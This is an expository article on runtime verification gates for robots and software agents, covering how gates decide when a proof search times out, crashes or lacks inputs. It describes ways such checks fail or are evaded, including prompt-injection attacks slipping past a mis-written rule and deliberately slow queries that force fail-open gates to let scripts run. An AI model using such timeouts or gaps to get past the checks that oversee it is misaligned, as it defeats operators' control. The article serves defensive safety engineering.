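# Timeouts and default denial when a runtime proof search does not finish

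## Verification gates and why a proof search may not finish

A verification gate is a component that permits or refuses each action an automated system proposes, before the action takes effect. It relies on a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the action is safe. Researchers have proposed such gates for machines that move among people and for software agents that can change files or spend money. A search for a proof can run for hours or never end, but the action may be due in a tenth of a second, so the gate sometimes has to permit or refuse it before the search finishes.

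Designers can decide in advance what a gate does when a proof search does not finish. Under default-deny, which many engineers call fail-closed, the gate permits an action only if the verifier has completed a proof. Under fail-open, the action goes ahead when the check gives no answer. Default-deny seems the obvious choice for anything dangerous, and it requires a fallback to replace the refused action that is itself safe.

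### What meets at the gate

A cart might carry boxes through a warehouse where people also walk, with a controller that proposes a speed and a steering angle every 100 milliseconds. The cart keeps rolling while the verifier checks a proposal. A software agent that handles a company's invoices might ask to pay a supplier. That payment can usually wait a minute, but the money may be hard to get back once it has been sent.

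In both cases the verifier needs a mathematical world model and a formal safety specification before it can prove anything. The world model describes how actions change the world. For the cart, it covers braking distance, floor grip, sensor error and how fast a person can step into the aisle. For the payment, it covers the ledger, the supplier records and what the bank does with an instruction. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The cart's might require that the probability of touching a person in the next few seconds is at most ε, a small number that the operator sets beforehand. The agent's might require that the payee is on an approved list, the amount matches an open invoice, and nobody has already paid that invoice.

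When a proposal arrives, the gate reads the current state from sensors or records and sends the verifier the claim that the proposed action, taken from this state, meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The verifier searches until it finds a proof, finds a refutation (a case in which the action breaks the specification), gives up, or exhausts its time budget, which is the time or counted computation it may spend on one decision. If it finds neither a proof nor a refutation, the result is "unknown". The gate then turns the result into a yes or a no.

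In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to systems built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They don't claim that these parts are new, and trace them back at least to a problem-solving program that Newell and Simon published in 1961. Together, the parts allow the AI that proposes actions to remain a black box, because none of its outputs reaches the world without the verifier's approval. The framework covers static verification, where the verifier proves a whole controller safe once, before deployment, and runtime verification, where it works while the system is running. A static proof of the cart's controller can take a weekend, but a runtime proof about the cart's next move has to finish within 100 milliseconds.

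Any such proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound: if the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1−δ)ⁿ. If δ is 0.001 and n is 1,000, that lower bound is only about 37%. Even a flawless proof can therefore leave considerable risk, however the gate handles timeouts.

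### Sound, complete, incomplete

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true claim. Under default-deny, a lapse in soundness can let a dangerous action through, while incompleteness causes false rejections, in which the gate refuses safe actions. Designers usually give up completeness first. A time budget makes even a complete verifier incomplete in practice, because a gate that waits ten seconds will refuse a safe action whose proof takes eleven.

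Soundness applies only to the claim as written, so a sound verifier will certify the wrong property if the specification is wrong. People and language models both write specifications badly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated plain-language planning problems into a formal language. Its output had valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the correct meaning in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do much better.

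Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for humans to read and check). At level 9 the verifier produces a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. At levels 6 and 7 it produces an estimate that would converge on the truth if it ran forever. They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where there is a known limit on how much the verifier has left uncovered at any given moment, so its result is usable even if it is stopped early. *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), also accepts level 7 (Dalrymple, 2024). This is a significant concession for a gate with a deadline, because convergence in the limit puts no bound on how wrong the estimate is after 100 milliseconds.

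### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding two whole numbers larger than one whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes a few seconds. Finding a proof also takes longer than checking one, and the gap is often far wider. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the two tasks to finding a needle in a haystack and then verifying that it is a needle, and note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a proof checker.

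Dalrymple builds his safeguard, which he calls a "gatekeeper", on this gap. Powerful AI models, which nobody needs to trust, search for a certificate, a record that lets a simple program confirm the answer. A small, formally verified checker then accepts or rejects the certificate. A typical certificate would establish that if condition A holds of the system at one time, the probability of condition B at a later time lies within a stated range. A classical example is the Lyapunov function, a quantity rather like energy that falls along every path the system can take and so shows that the system settles down. Inventing one for a complicated machine is hard, but confirming that a given candidate falls along every path is generally much easier.

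This solves the problem of trust but not the problem of time, because a fast checker is no use until there is a certificate to check. The gate could avoid searching by requiring the agent to attach a certificate to each request, but then the search happens upstream, and the agent has nothing to submit until it succeeds. In the thesis, AI systems use the checker to see whether their outputs are verifiable "and iterate until they are". That suits a controller under development, and perhaps a payment due on Friday, but the cart keeps moving during the search.

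A search that runs out of time also provides much less evidence than one that succeeds. Anyone can check a proof or a counterexample. A timeout generally provides no comparable evidence that a proof does not exist, only that this verifier did not find one on this machine within its budget.

### Why the search may not end

A proof search may not finish because the question it is trying to settle belongs to an undecidable class. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some program answers every question in the class correctly after finitely many steps. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever halt is undecidable. Suppose the payment agent asks to run a script, and the specification requires that the script never pay an unapproved account. If scripts can be written in a general-purpose language with unlimited memory, every sound verifier will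 fail to prove some safe scripts safe, however long it runs. A small change can also make a decidable class undecidable. For example, questions about sums of whole-number variables are decidable, but questions that also involve multiplying those variables together are, in general, undecidable.

Undecidability applies to a class of questions as a whole, and many individual scripts still have short, easy safety proofs. Real computers have finite memory, so a verifier could in principle enumerate every state. Designers can also restrict requests to a language in which the questions stay decidable. Checking a single payment of a fixed amount to a named payee does not run into undecidability.

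A decidable question can still take far too long to answer. If safety depends on n yes-or-no conditions, there are 2ⁿ combinations, about a billion at n = 30, and each further condition doubles the count. Good verifiers skip most combinations, but for many problems every known method still takes exponentially more work in some cases as the problem grows. The cart has this problem if it uses a neural network to recognise obstacles. In common designs, each unit of the network is either active or inactive on a given input, and a verifier that must give an exact answer may have to consider a great many patterns of activity.

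Dalrymple argues for verifying at runtime because verification can require exponential computation, and a runtime verifier only has to deal with the current situation. Even a single situation can be hard to verify, however. Dantas and colleagues found that model checking, which explores the states a system can reach, becomes intractable as an agent's plans grow longer and its vocabulary of actions larger. The verified systems in their survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and none of the studies demonstrated model checking on realistic tasks with hundreds. Solvers often finish quickly despite bad worst cases, and how much work a gate blocks depends heavily on how much their run times vary.

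The remaining cause is approximation. To avoid exponential work, many verifiers replace the exact set of possible outcomes with a larger, simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set is safe, so is the exact one, which keeps the verifier sound. If the larger set includes a forbidden outcome, the verifier cannot determine whether the exact set does too. For example, a verifier that records only that x lies between 0 and 1 may treat the two occurrences of x in x − x separately and compute a range of −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. Similarly, the cart's computed region of possible positions may overlap a person even though no possible path would reach them. The search then stops with the result unknown, perhaps after a millisecond.

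The verifier has to refine the calculation, because running the same one for longer would not change the result. It usually does this by splitting the set into smaller pieces and treating each separately. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of quantities involved, so the verifier often has to choose between a coarse approximation and an exponential running time.

An over-cautious world model can cause refusals that look like timeouts from outside. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to over-approximate what might happen, where feasible, and suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. If the cart's model allows a pedestrian to leap sideways at sprinting speed, no useful movement near a pedestrian is safe according to the model. The verifier may quickly find a refutation that is correct under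 this model, but the gate will still refuse a move that was actually harmless, and only a better model would prevent that.

Dantas and colleagues conclude that no existing approach for language-model agents is sound, complete and scalable while also using a faithful specification and keeping the agent useful. The undecidability results mean that no approach can be both sound and complete for agents that may run arbitrary programs. For narrower agents, the obstacle is the time and computation that proofs take, which could change as provers improve. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the ARIA thesis, Ammann is hopeful about AI-driven proof search but warns that some proofs may not be tractable, such as a proof that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable.

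### What the proposals provide for when verification fails

In the guaranteed-safe AI literature, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that operators cannot simply switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use. They call for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. The backup, which may have several levels, maintains a smaller core specification under weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Weaker assumptions let the guarantee hold in more situations but leave fewer premises for the proof. Requiring less safety behaviour keeps the proof feasible.

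Dalrymple describes a "backup" policy that the system switches to "when safety verification of the high-performance policy fails". The backup should have stronger guarantees across a wider variety of situations, but it would perform the task less well. For the cart, it might be a controller that only slows down and stops.

In the position paper, the backup takes over when runtime monitors detect signs that the world model no longer fits, for example because the car has left the conditions its designers assumed. In the thesis, it takes over when verification fails, which could mean either that the verifier has refuted the safety claim or only that it has not proved it. A timeout counts as a failure only in the second sense.

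Neither the position paper nor the thesis, in its main text, sets a rule for timeouts. Dalrymple asks for a runtime verifier "fast enough to run in real-time" but does not say what the system should do when the verifier is too slow. Dalrymple and colleagues come closest with a rule that operators may deploy a system for a limited period, after which operations shut down or move to a safe mode unless the system has been successfully verified for redeployment. The rule applies whenever verification has not succeeded, so it covers an unfinished search as well as a refuted claim. If the period were shortened to 100 milliseconds, the rule would become default-deny for each of the cart's moves, though Dalrymple and colleagues do not extend it that way.

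Dalrymple later stopped selecting a team for the programme's main machine-learning phase. He explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that he now expected frontier AI companies to develop many of the required capabilities anyway. Ammann, who has taken over as programme director, reports that the £18 million earmarked for that work went to open-source tools for modelling and proof, and that the programme ends in late 2027. Total funding is £59 million, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, and £22 million of it goes to eight projects testing whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. ARIA also dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications, which would include the warehouse cart, while letting existing projects finish.

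Dalrymple had placed the backup policy in the machine-learning area, which was cancelled. In the revised thesis, Ammann keeps the idea as one possible application, in which a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller have a certificate for their combined behaviour. Like Dalrymple, she gives no rule for a proof that is not finished in time.

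## Turning a solver's result into a decision

Working code needs a rule for what to do when a proof doesn't finish. Several groups published gates or similar checks in 2026, and they chose different rules, partly because a wrong refusal has different consequences for them.

### Six results and four rules

A gate has to turn six possible results into a yes or a no. Only two of them, a proof and a refutation, settle the claim. The other four leave it open: the verifier gives up, it reaches its time limit, it crashes or the network connection to it drops, or the gate lacks an input that the claim depends on, such as a reading from a sensor that has stopped responding.

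A timeout is worth recording separately from other unknown results, because more time might settle the question. pyfcstm's documentation page *BMC solving, witnesses, and replay boundaries* describes a tool that checks state machines with the Z3 solver. Z3 attaches a reason to each unknown result, and the tool reports a timeout only when the reason is a timeout.

Missing inputs are easy to overlook. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS 2 Robot Architectures* (Damera and Baras, 2026) describes a monitor that compares a robot's running software with its design every five seconds. Where the design leaves a value open, the monitor counts the item as "not compared" rather than as agreeing. In one run, all 8 of the message-delivery settings it compared agreed, and 2 more were not compared. A log that listed only disagreements would have left out those 2.

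Default-deny and fail-open each treat all four open results the same way. A risk-dependent rule refuses high-risk actions when there is no answer and allows low-risk ones. A loss-weighing rule compares the expected loss from going ahead with the loss from refusing.

| Result | Default-deny | Fail-open | Risk-dependent | Cost-weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
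| Refuted | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, unless the expected loss is below the cost of refusing |
| Unknown (search gave up) | Refuse | Permit | Refuse if high-risk; otherwise permit and log | Permit only if the expected loss is below the cost of refusing |
| Timeout | Refuse | Permit | Same, and repeated timeouts change the operating mode | Same, using the estimate from before the search |
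| Crash | Refuse | Permit | Same as for a timeout | Same as for a timeout |
| Missing input | Refuse | Permit | Refuse if high-risk, or if the risk depends on the missing input | Same, with a higher estimate of harm if the input matters |

### Why default-deny never permits an unproved action

Under default-deny, the time budget affects how many actions the gate permits, but every action it permits has a proof. Suppose an agent proposes action a in state s, and the verifier has time budget B.

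1. The gate permits a only if the verifier returns "proved" within B.
2. A sound verifier returns "proved" only if a, taken from s, meets the specification in the world model.
3. Therefore every action that the gate permits meets the specification in the world model.

The conclusion holds for any budget B, even zero, in which case the gate refuses everything. A longer budget can turn an unknown result into a proof or a refutation, but it cannot produce a proof of a false claim.

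The conclusion holds only within the world model. It also assumes that no bug makes the verifier unsound. Dalrymple's small certificate checker would reduce the risk of such a bug. The action that takes effect must also be the one the verifier examined.

The gate itself can also crash, and then its rule for crashes never runs. If the payment agent's software calls the gate, gets no reply and pays anyway, the system fails open no matter how strict the gate's own code is. Designers can prevent this by making the gate the only route to the bank, for example by giving it the only copy of the credentials.

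The argument also leaves open whether refusing is safe. If the cart is rolling towards someone and the proposed action is to brake, refusing it may be more dangerous than allowing it.

### The polarity of the query

Many verifiers prove safety by searching for a violation. They combine the world model, the current state, the proposed action and the negation of the specification into one formula, and a solver looks for values that make the formula true. For the cart, these might be a floor grip, a sensor error and a pedestrian's path that together lead to a collision. If the solver returns "satisfiable", it has found a violation. Only "unsatisfiable" proves safety, because it means that the model contains no violation.

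Code that permits an action only when the solver returns "unsatisfiable" will refuse it on a timeout, and on any result the programmer did not anticipate. A programmer might naturally write code that instead refuses only on "satisfiable" and permits the action otherwise. That code behaves correctly in every test in which the solver finishes, but it permits the action on a timeout, so the gate fails open although nobody chose that rule.

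The meaning of "satisfiable" reverses when the solver searches for something desirable. If the query is whether the cart can reach a safe stop, "satisfiable" proves that it can, and the solution describes the stop. pyfcstm converts the solver's result into a verdict of true, false or undecided for both kinds of query. The verdict is undecided if the result is unknown or the main search times out. A gate that permits only when the verdict is "true" does not need to track which kind of query was run.

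An "unsatisfiable" result does not prove that an action is safe if the assumptions contradict each other, for example because a faulty sensor reports a speed that the world model rules out. The formula then has no solutions, so the solver finds no violation, perhaps within a millisecond, whether or not the action is safe. After an "unsatisfiable" result, pyfcstm therefore removes the violation from the formula and checks whether the scenario is possible at all.

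A search over a limited number of steps can also stop too early to find a violation. Suppose the cart must stop within two seconds of a person appearing, but the search covers only one second. It finds no violation because the deadline falls after the search ends. The pyfcstm documentation gives an example with a response that can never happen. The response is due within two steps, but the search covers only one, so the main search returns "unsatisfiable" for a requirement that is certain to fail. A follow-up check finds the obligation still open at the end of the search, so the tool reports "incomplete". It reports the same if the follow-up check times out or never runs.

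Rules written without a solver also have a polarity, which determines what happens when information is missing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles companies' written policies into rules that check each tool call by a language-model agent. A prohibition blocks a call while some condition holds, and a precondition blocks a call until some condition holds. If a supplier's approval record is missing, the prohibition "never pay an unapproved supplier" lets the payment through, but the precondition "pay only approved suppliers" blocks it. The compiler therefore favours preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

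A prohibition that lacks its input can let an attack through, as Yu and colleagues found when they tested their gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text to hijack the agent. In the benchmark's simulation of Slack, a messaging service, one prohibition checked for an argument that the guarded tool did not have. Its condition was therefore always false, the rule never fired, and the agent carried out the attack in 15 of 105 test pairs. Replacing the rule with a broader one that read the right arguments cut this to zero, but also cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. Part of that loss probably comes from the new rule being stricter than the original, so the figures don't isolate the effect of blocking on missing inputs.

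Blocking on a missing fact can also make the fact impossible to obtain. In one raw compilation, an instruction to authenticate the user before doing anything else became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, until the user was authenticated. The compiler now detects this kind of deadlock within a single rule, but two rules can still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other.

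### How published designs handle a missing answer

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, chose to fail open on crashes. They put four short programs between an airline's customer-service agent and its booking database. Each program checks a proposed change against the current records and rejects it if it breaks a rule, such as the conditions for cancelling a ticket. If a program crashes, the surrounding software logs the error and lets the change through, so that faults in the programs do not cause new false rejections.

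Allowing a change when a gate crashes has some merit. The gate programs are short and involve no open-ended search, so exceptions should be rare, and without the gates every change would have gone through. The gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, from 29.6% to 42.0% of trials, and crashes that blocked valid changes could have reduced that gain. False rejections were already a problem, since one of the four gates was right only 5% of the time when it fired.

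However, the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including forbidden ones. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the agent's failures left the database in a wrong state without any error from a tool. So when a gate crashes, there may be nothing else to stop a forbidden change. They say their gates guarantee that a known forbidden change is blocked whenever the rule applies, but with fail-open handling this is true only while the gate's code runs without an exception. Unusual records may be more likely both to crash a gate and to involve a violation. If so, counting crashes would understate the risk.

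A risk-dependent rule can avoid this trade-off for the most dangerous actions. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a "Safety Oracle", typically a learned model, that scores each proposed action and estimates how uncertain the score is. The oracle supplies no proof, but the gate around it has the same deadline problem. If the oracle takes too long, the gate blocks high-risk actions, such as irreversible operations, the use of privileged tools and high-impact physical movements, and opens a priority audit case. The gate may let lower-risk actions through if it logs and escalates them.

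Repeated timeouts trip a circuit breaker, which moves the whole deployment into a degraded mode. This is meant to keep a slow or unavailable oracle from causing cascading failures. Malomgré and Simoens list latency among the subjects that need more study, and their two demonstrations test uncertain scores rather than timeouts. Their timeout rule is reasonable but still lacks published measurements.

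The rule also depends heavily on how the system classifies risk. The system has to make this classification before the deadline, without waiting for the verifier. The classification also has to account for what happens after a refusal, which can reverse the usual advice, as in one robot system.

*AGM* (Gao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for a robot arm that picks up and places an object a set number of times. The system records a grasp or placement as done only after a verifier has checked it, and this record determines what the arm does next. On the physical robot, a failed query to the verifier returns a special value that is neither yes nor no. The system then leaves the record unchanged, waits and retries the query. The paper states that a verdict is "never synthesized from a failed query".

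Recording successes without verifying them can greatly reduce how many episodes a controller completes. On one simulated task, a controller that counted every attempt as a success completed 32% of episodes, against 100% for the version that verified them. The difference was small on a task of dropping cubes into a bin, at 82% without verification and 84% with it, because a cube released there almost always lands where it should.

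After two or three consecutive rejections, depending on the action, the controller still records the step as done without approval, and a separate timeout breaks any remaining deadlock. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this keeps the robot from stalling but may introduce an error into the record. They discarded episodes on the physical robot in which the verification service failed, so their success rates do not show how well holding and retrying works.

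The system is most permissive where the action is irreversible. It accepts a placement on a flat target if the verifier's score is at least 0.5, but accepts a drop into the bin at 0.05. If it wrongly rejects a drop, the robot adds another cube that it cannot take out. Applying the strict threshold to the bin reduced success from 84% to 74%. Malomgré and Simoens treat irreversibility as a reason to refuse because refusing leaves the world as it is, but for this robot a refusal leads to another irreversible action.

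### Putting a price on refusal

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, compare the two costs directly. Their gate is for agents that act on remembered facts, such as a delivery address that may be out of date. It permits an action only if all of these conditions hold:

- The expected loss is at most a set limit δ.
- The expected loss is at most κ, the cost of abstaining.
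- The probability of a loss greater than δ is at most ε.

If any of them fails, the gate refuses, unless a further check is worth its price.

Suppose the payment agent's stored bank details have a 5% chance of being wrong, a payment to the wrong account is lost entirely, and refusing costs the company £20 in staff time. Ignoring δ and ε, paying without a check beats refusing for any invoice below £400, since 5% of £400 is £20. If a check is available that costs £2 and is right 90% of the time, the formulas of Wang and colleagues imply that the agent should pay invoices up to about £107 without checking, and check first between £107 and about £3,040. Above that it should refuse without checking, because even a favourable check would leave a 0.6% chance of error. On a £3,040 invoice, that is an expected loss of nearly £18, and adding the price of the check makes refusing at least as good.

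If the check times out, the gate still has only its original estimate of 5%, and the dividing line between paying and refusing returns to £400. The gate would pay a £300 invoice unchecked and refuse a £500 one, although it had selected both for checking. The limits δ and ε can prevent the unchecked payment. If δ is £100 and ε is 1%, the gate refuses both invoices, because each carries a 5% chance of losing more than £100.

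A cost-weighing gate permits actions based on estimates, so its decisions are only as good as those estimates. In one simulated environment, Wang and colleagues' gate let no harmful actions through in the cases they could evaluate. In a second environment, where they applied only the core of the method, it let harmful actions through in 7.89% of cases. Default denial with a sound verifier would permit no actions that are harmful according to the world model, but it might also permit far fewer actions overall. A verifier that has a valid bound when it is stopped could give a cost-weighing gate more reliable numbers.

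### Clocks and counted steps

If the time budget is a wall-clock limit, the search stops after, say, 80 milliseconds. This fits the cart's deadline, but the result depends on the processor's speed and on what else the computer is doing, so the same query might produce a proof on one run and a timeout on another.

A counted limit stops the search after a fixed amount of internal work. Z3 has such a resource limit, and the proof assistant Lean counts memory allocations. A single-threaded search with a counted limit should stop at the same point every time if the input, software version, settings and random seed are the same. Investigators can then replay a decision after an accident, and engineers can find out whether an update to the verifier caused a new refusal. With a wall-clock limit, repeating the query may give a different result.

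The same amount of counted work can take different amounts of time, so a counted limit cannot guarantee that the cart gets its answer within 100 milliseconds. A gate can add a wall-clock limit to meet that deadline, but the counted limit should be low enough to end nearly every long search first. If the gate logs which limit ended each search, investigators know which timeouts they can reproduce.

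One decision often requires several checks, which have to share the time available. pyfcstm uses a single wall-clock budget for the whole sequence. It first checks whether the modelled program can hit an error such as division by zero, then runs the main search and any follow-up checks. If the budget is 100 milliseconds and the early checks take 70, the main search gets at most 30. If each of five checks had its own 100 milliseconds, the sequence could take half a second, and the cart would miss several decisions in that time.

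When the shared budget runs out, pyfcstm skips the remaining checks and marks them "not_checked". A default-deny gate has to treat that mark as missing evidence. For example, the main search might return "unsatisfiable" with no time left to check whether the assumptions were consistent. The tool computes its verdict without the consistency check, so a gate that relies on the verdict would have to look at that check's result separately before permitting the action.

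### Late proofs and retries

A correct proof may be useless if it arrives late, because it shows that an action is safe from a particular state, and that state may have changed. If a cart travels at 2 metres per second and the proof takes 140 milliseconds, the cart is 28 centimetres past the position the proof assumes. The gate should discard the proof unless it also covers the new state.

Even a proof that meets the deadline is slightly out of date, because a cart travelling at 2 metres per second moves 18 centimetres during a 90-millisecond search. The verifier can allow for this by predicting where the cart will be when the action takes effect and proving that the action is safe for every position within the margin of error. This stronger claim is usually harder to prove.

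With software agents, another process may change the records between the check and the action. The verifier may prove that nobody has paid an invoice, and then a colleague pays it before the agent does. The ledger can prevent a double payment by accepting the agent's instruction only if the relevant records still have the version number that the verifier read. If they have changed, the gate needs a new proof. Similarly, when new evidence makes it very likely that a fact behind the action is false, Wang and colleagues' gate sends the agent back to plan again instead of carrying out the old proposal.

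Repeating an unfinished search under the same step limit normally gives the same result, so a retry needs a higher limit, a simpler action or a new state. Under a wall-clock limit, a retry may succeed just because the computer is less busy. Retries are harmless if the verifier is sound, because a proof is valid whichever attempt finds it. But if the verifier sometimes approves unsafe actions, each retry adds another chance of a wrong approval. If that chance is an independent 1% per attempt, an agent that tries 50 times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one.

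Retrying the action is riskier than retrying the check. If the bank's reply to a payment instruction times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a second instruction could pay the supplier twice. Yu and colleagues require fresh approval for each attempt to write data. Their gate uses up the user's confirmation when it permits an attempt, even if the attempt fails. They argue that an agent retrying on its own could otherwise drift far from what the user approved.

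### Deliberately slow queries

People who can influence what an agent proposes may be able to deliberately make the verifier time out. For example, a supplier might send the payment agent a document that leads it to propose a script too complicated to verify within the time limit. A gate that fails open would then let the script run, even if the verifier's logic has no flaws.

A risk-dependent gate blocks this for high-risk actions, so an attacker would try to make a harmful action look low-risk, perhaps by splitting one large payment into many small ones. Counting the combined value of recent payments would help. An attacker might also send enough slow queries to trip the circuit breaker, which would relax the checks or stop all work for every user, depending on how the degraded mode is designed.

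When a gate weighs the harm of allowing an action against the harm of refusing it, a query that times out leaves it with only its earlier estimate of the risk. An attacker benefits whenever that estimate is low enough to permit the action. False claims of urgency could also help the attacker if the gate lets them raise the assumed harm of refusing.

Under default-deny, a slow query cannot let an unproved action run, but it can still block useful work. If many agents share one verifier, a few slow queries may use up the time that the others need, so each agent should have its own time budget. An attacker may also want the refusal itself. If the agent is trying to cancel a fraudulent payment, the attacker only needs to delay the proof until the money has gone.

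## Verifiers that can be stopped early

Some verifiers have a usable result even when their time runs out. An anytime algorithm produces a rough answer early and usually improves it the longer it runs. An anytime verifier might show after 20 milliseconds that the cart's proposed move has at most a 30% chance of causing harm, and after 80 milliseconds that the chance is at most 1%. If the specification allows 2%, the gate can permit the move at 80 milliseconds without waiting for the exact probability.

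An anytime algorithm is interruptible if the gate can stop it at any moment without warning and still get a result. A contract algorithm must be given its budget at the start, because the budget determines how finely it calculates. If its budget is 80 milliseconds and the gate stops it after 60, it may not have produced a result.

Designers can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly, doubling the budget each time from 1 millisecond to 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeping the latest finished answer. If the gate stops this sequence at any point after the first run finishes, the last finished run will have had more than a quarter of the total time. The cart decides every 100 milliseconds, so a contract algorithm may suit it well. Interruptible algorithms are more useful when the deadline can move, for example because a person has just stepped into the aisle.

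### Which partial results a gate can use

A partial result is useful to a default-deny gate only if it never understates the risk. If the specification limits the probability of harm to ε, the verifier needs an upper bound on that probability that holds whenever the gate might stop it. Once the bound falls to ε or below, the true probability must be within the limit too. If the specification forbids certain states, the verifier needs a set that contains every state the system could reach.

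The bounds don't have to improve steadily. If every upper bound is valid, the gate can keep the lowest one so far.

Many algorithms produce partial results that err the other way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called SobolBox that tries many inputs to a neural network and searches for its most extreme outputs. It may miss an extreme, so the range it finds can be narrower than the true range. SobolBox still reports that a property holds if the range it found contains no violation. Its entry in the report describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers credited it with 204 proofs and marked only 2 of its results as incorrect, so it may be a good tool for finding faults, but a gate that relied on it would still permit actions without a proof.

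### Shrinking the set of reachable states

Reachability analysis computes all the states a system could enter within a given time, or more often a larger set that contains them. Bogomolov, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2023) point out in *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* that a tighter set takes longer to compute.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a method called face-lifting, which encloses the possible states in a box with one dimension for each quantity, such as position or speed. The algorithm works as follows:

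1. Start with a box that contains every state the vehicle could be in now, allowing for sensor error.
2. Bound how fast the states near each face of the box could be changing, and move the face far enough to enclose everything that could happen during one time step.
3. If the new box overlaps the forbidden region, mark the result "uncertain".
4. Repeat from the new box until the steps cover the whole period of interest.
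5. If computing time remains, start again from the original box with a step half as long.

Suppose the cart is travelling at 2 metres per second and proposes to brake at 2 metres per second squared. It will stop after one second and 1 metre. A person is standing 1.3 metres ahead. If the verifier takes a single one-second step, it uses the cart's highest speed throughout, which gives an upper bound of 2 metres on the stopping distance. With two half-second steps, it uses 2 metres per second for the first and 1 metre per second for the second, and the bound falls to 1.5 metres. With four steps the bound is 1.25 metres, and the verifier has proved that the cart will stop in time.

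In this example, a step of h seconds gives a bound of 1 + h metres. The bound is never less than the true stopping distance, so the gate can safely use the bound from any completed pass. If the person were 1.05 metres away, the verifier would need 32 steps in its final pass and 63 steps altogether. Each pass has twice as many steps as the previous one, so the earlier passes together take about as many steps as the last.

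Tran and colleagues cite a soundness lemma that the computed set contains all possible trajectories over the period. The algorithm reports safety as either "true" or "uncertain" and never refutes it.

The published pseudocode checks the clock only between passes, so a pass that starts just before the deadline can overrun it. If a separate timer stopped a pass halfway, the safety variable might still be "true" even though the boxes covered only half the period. The gate should therefore use the result of the last completed pass. The pseudocode also sets every later step to half the original step rather than half the current one, so a third pass would repeat the second. This is probably a mistake, since the text describes repeated improvement.

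The proof is also limited to what would happen if the vehicle held its current control input for two seconds. The controller chooses a new input every 200 milliseconds, so to prove more, the verifier would have to model the later inputs as well.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on a search mission with eight quadcopters. Each quadcopter spent 10 milliseconds computing its reachable set, then exchanged sets with the others to check for collisions. The whole procedure took 18 to 29 milliseconds on average, and most of the time beyond the first 10 milliseconds was spent sending messages. Computing the control input took another 5 to 10 milliseconds, so the procedure and the control computation together fit within a quarter of the control period.

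Each exchanged set also has an expiry time. In one logged case, a quadcopter received a neighbour's two-second prediction and calculated that it could rely on it for another 1.645 seconds, after subtracting the prediction's age and 6 milliseconds for possible disagreement between the two clocks. To save time, the quadcopters send one large box instead of the hundreds of smaller ones they compute, which makes the check more conservative.

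These timings are averages over 100 samples, but a controller with a hard deadline needs a limit on the worst-case execution time (WCET). *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, a work-in-progress paper, therefore turns the method into a contract algorithm, which sets a fixed precision based on the time left before the deadline. The smallest worst-case bound on the paper's microprocessor was about 33 milliseconds. That was short enough for the cart, but a controller with a 10-millisecond deadline would need a faster chip or a simpler calculation.

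Bogomolov and colleagues note that reachable sets grow as predictions cover longer periods, so vehicles that avoid all of them become overly cautious. Faster computation removes some of this growth, but much of it comes from real uncertainty about what other vehicles will do.

### Splitting up a neural network's inputs

A neural network that recognises obstacles needs a different method. The verifier must show that the network gives an acceptable output for every input in some region, such as all images that differ only slightly from the one the camera took. Bound propagation does this quickly by calculating a range that must contain each unit's output, one layer at a time.

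A tiny network with two units and an input x between −1 and 1 shows why the calculated range can be too wide. The first unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second does the same with −x. The network adds the two outputs, which gives the absolute value of x, so its output is at most 1. Simple bound propagation finds that each unit's output lies between 0 and 1 and adds the ranges, giving a maximum of 2. If the specification allows at most 1.5, the verifier returns "unknown".

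Branch and bound continues by splitting the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit always outputs 0, so the total is at most 1. The same argument works for x between −1 and 0. Both halves satisfy the specification, so the proof is complete. In a larger network, the verifier sets aside each piece it proves safe and splits the others again, either by dividing the inputs or by treating a unit's active and inactive cases separately.

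Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. Over the whole range of x, the first unit's output is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second's is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, so the sum of the outputs is at most 1. Many leading tools use straight-line bounds like these because the bounds account for how the units' outputs depend on each other. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, also adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds and processes many pieces at once on a graphics processor.

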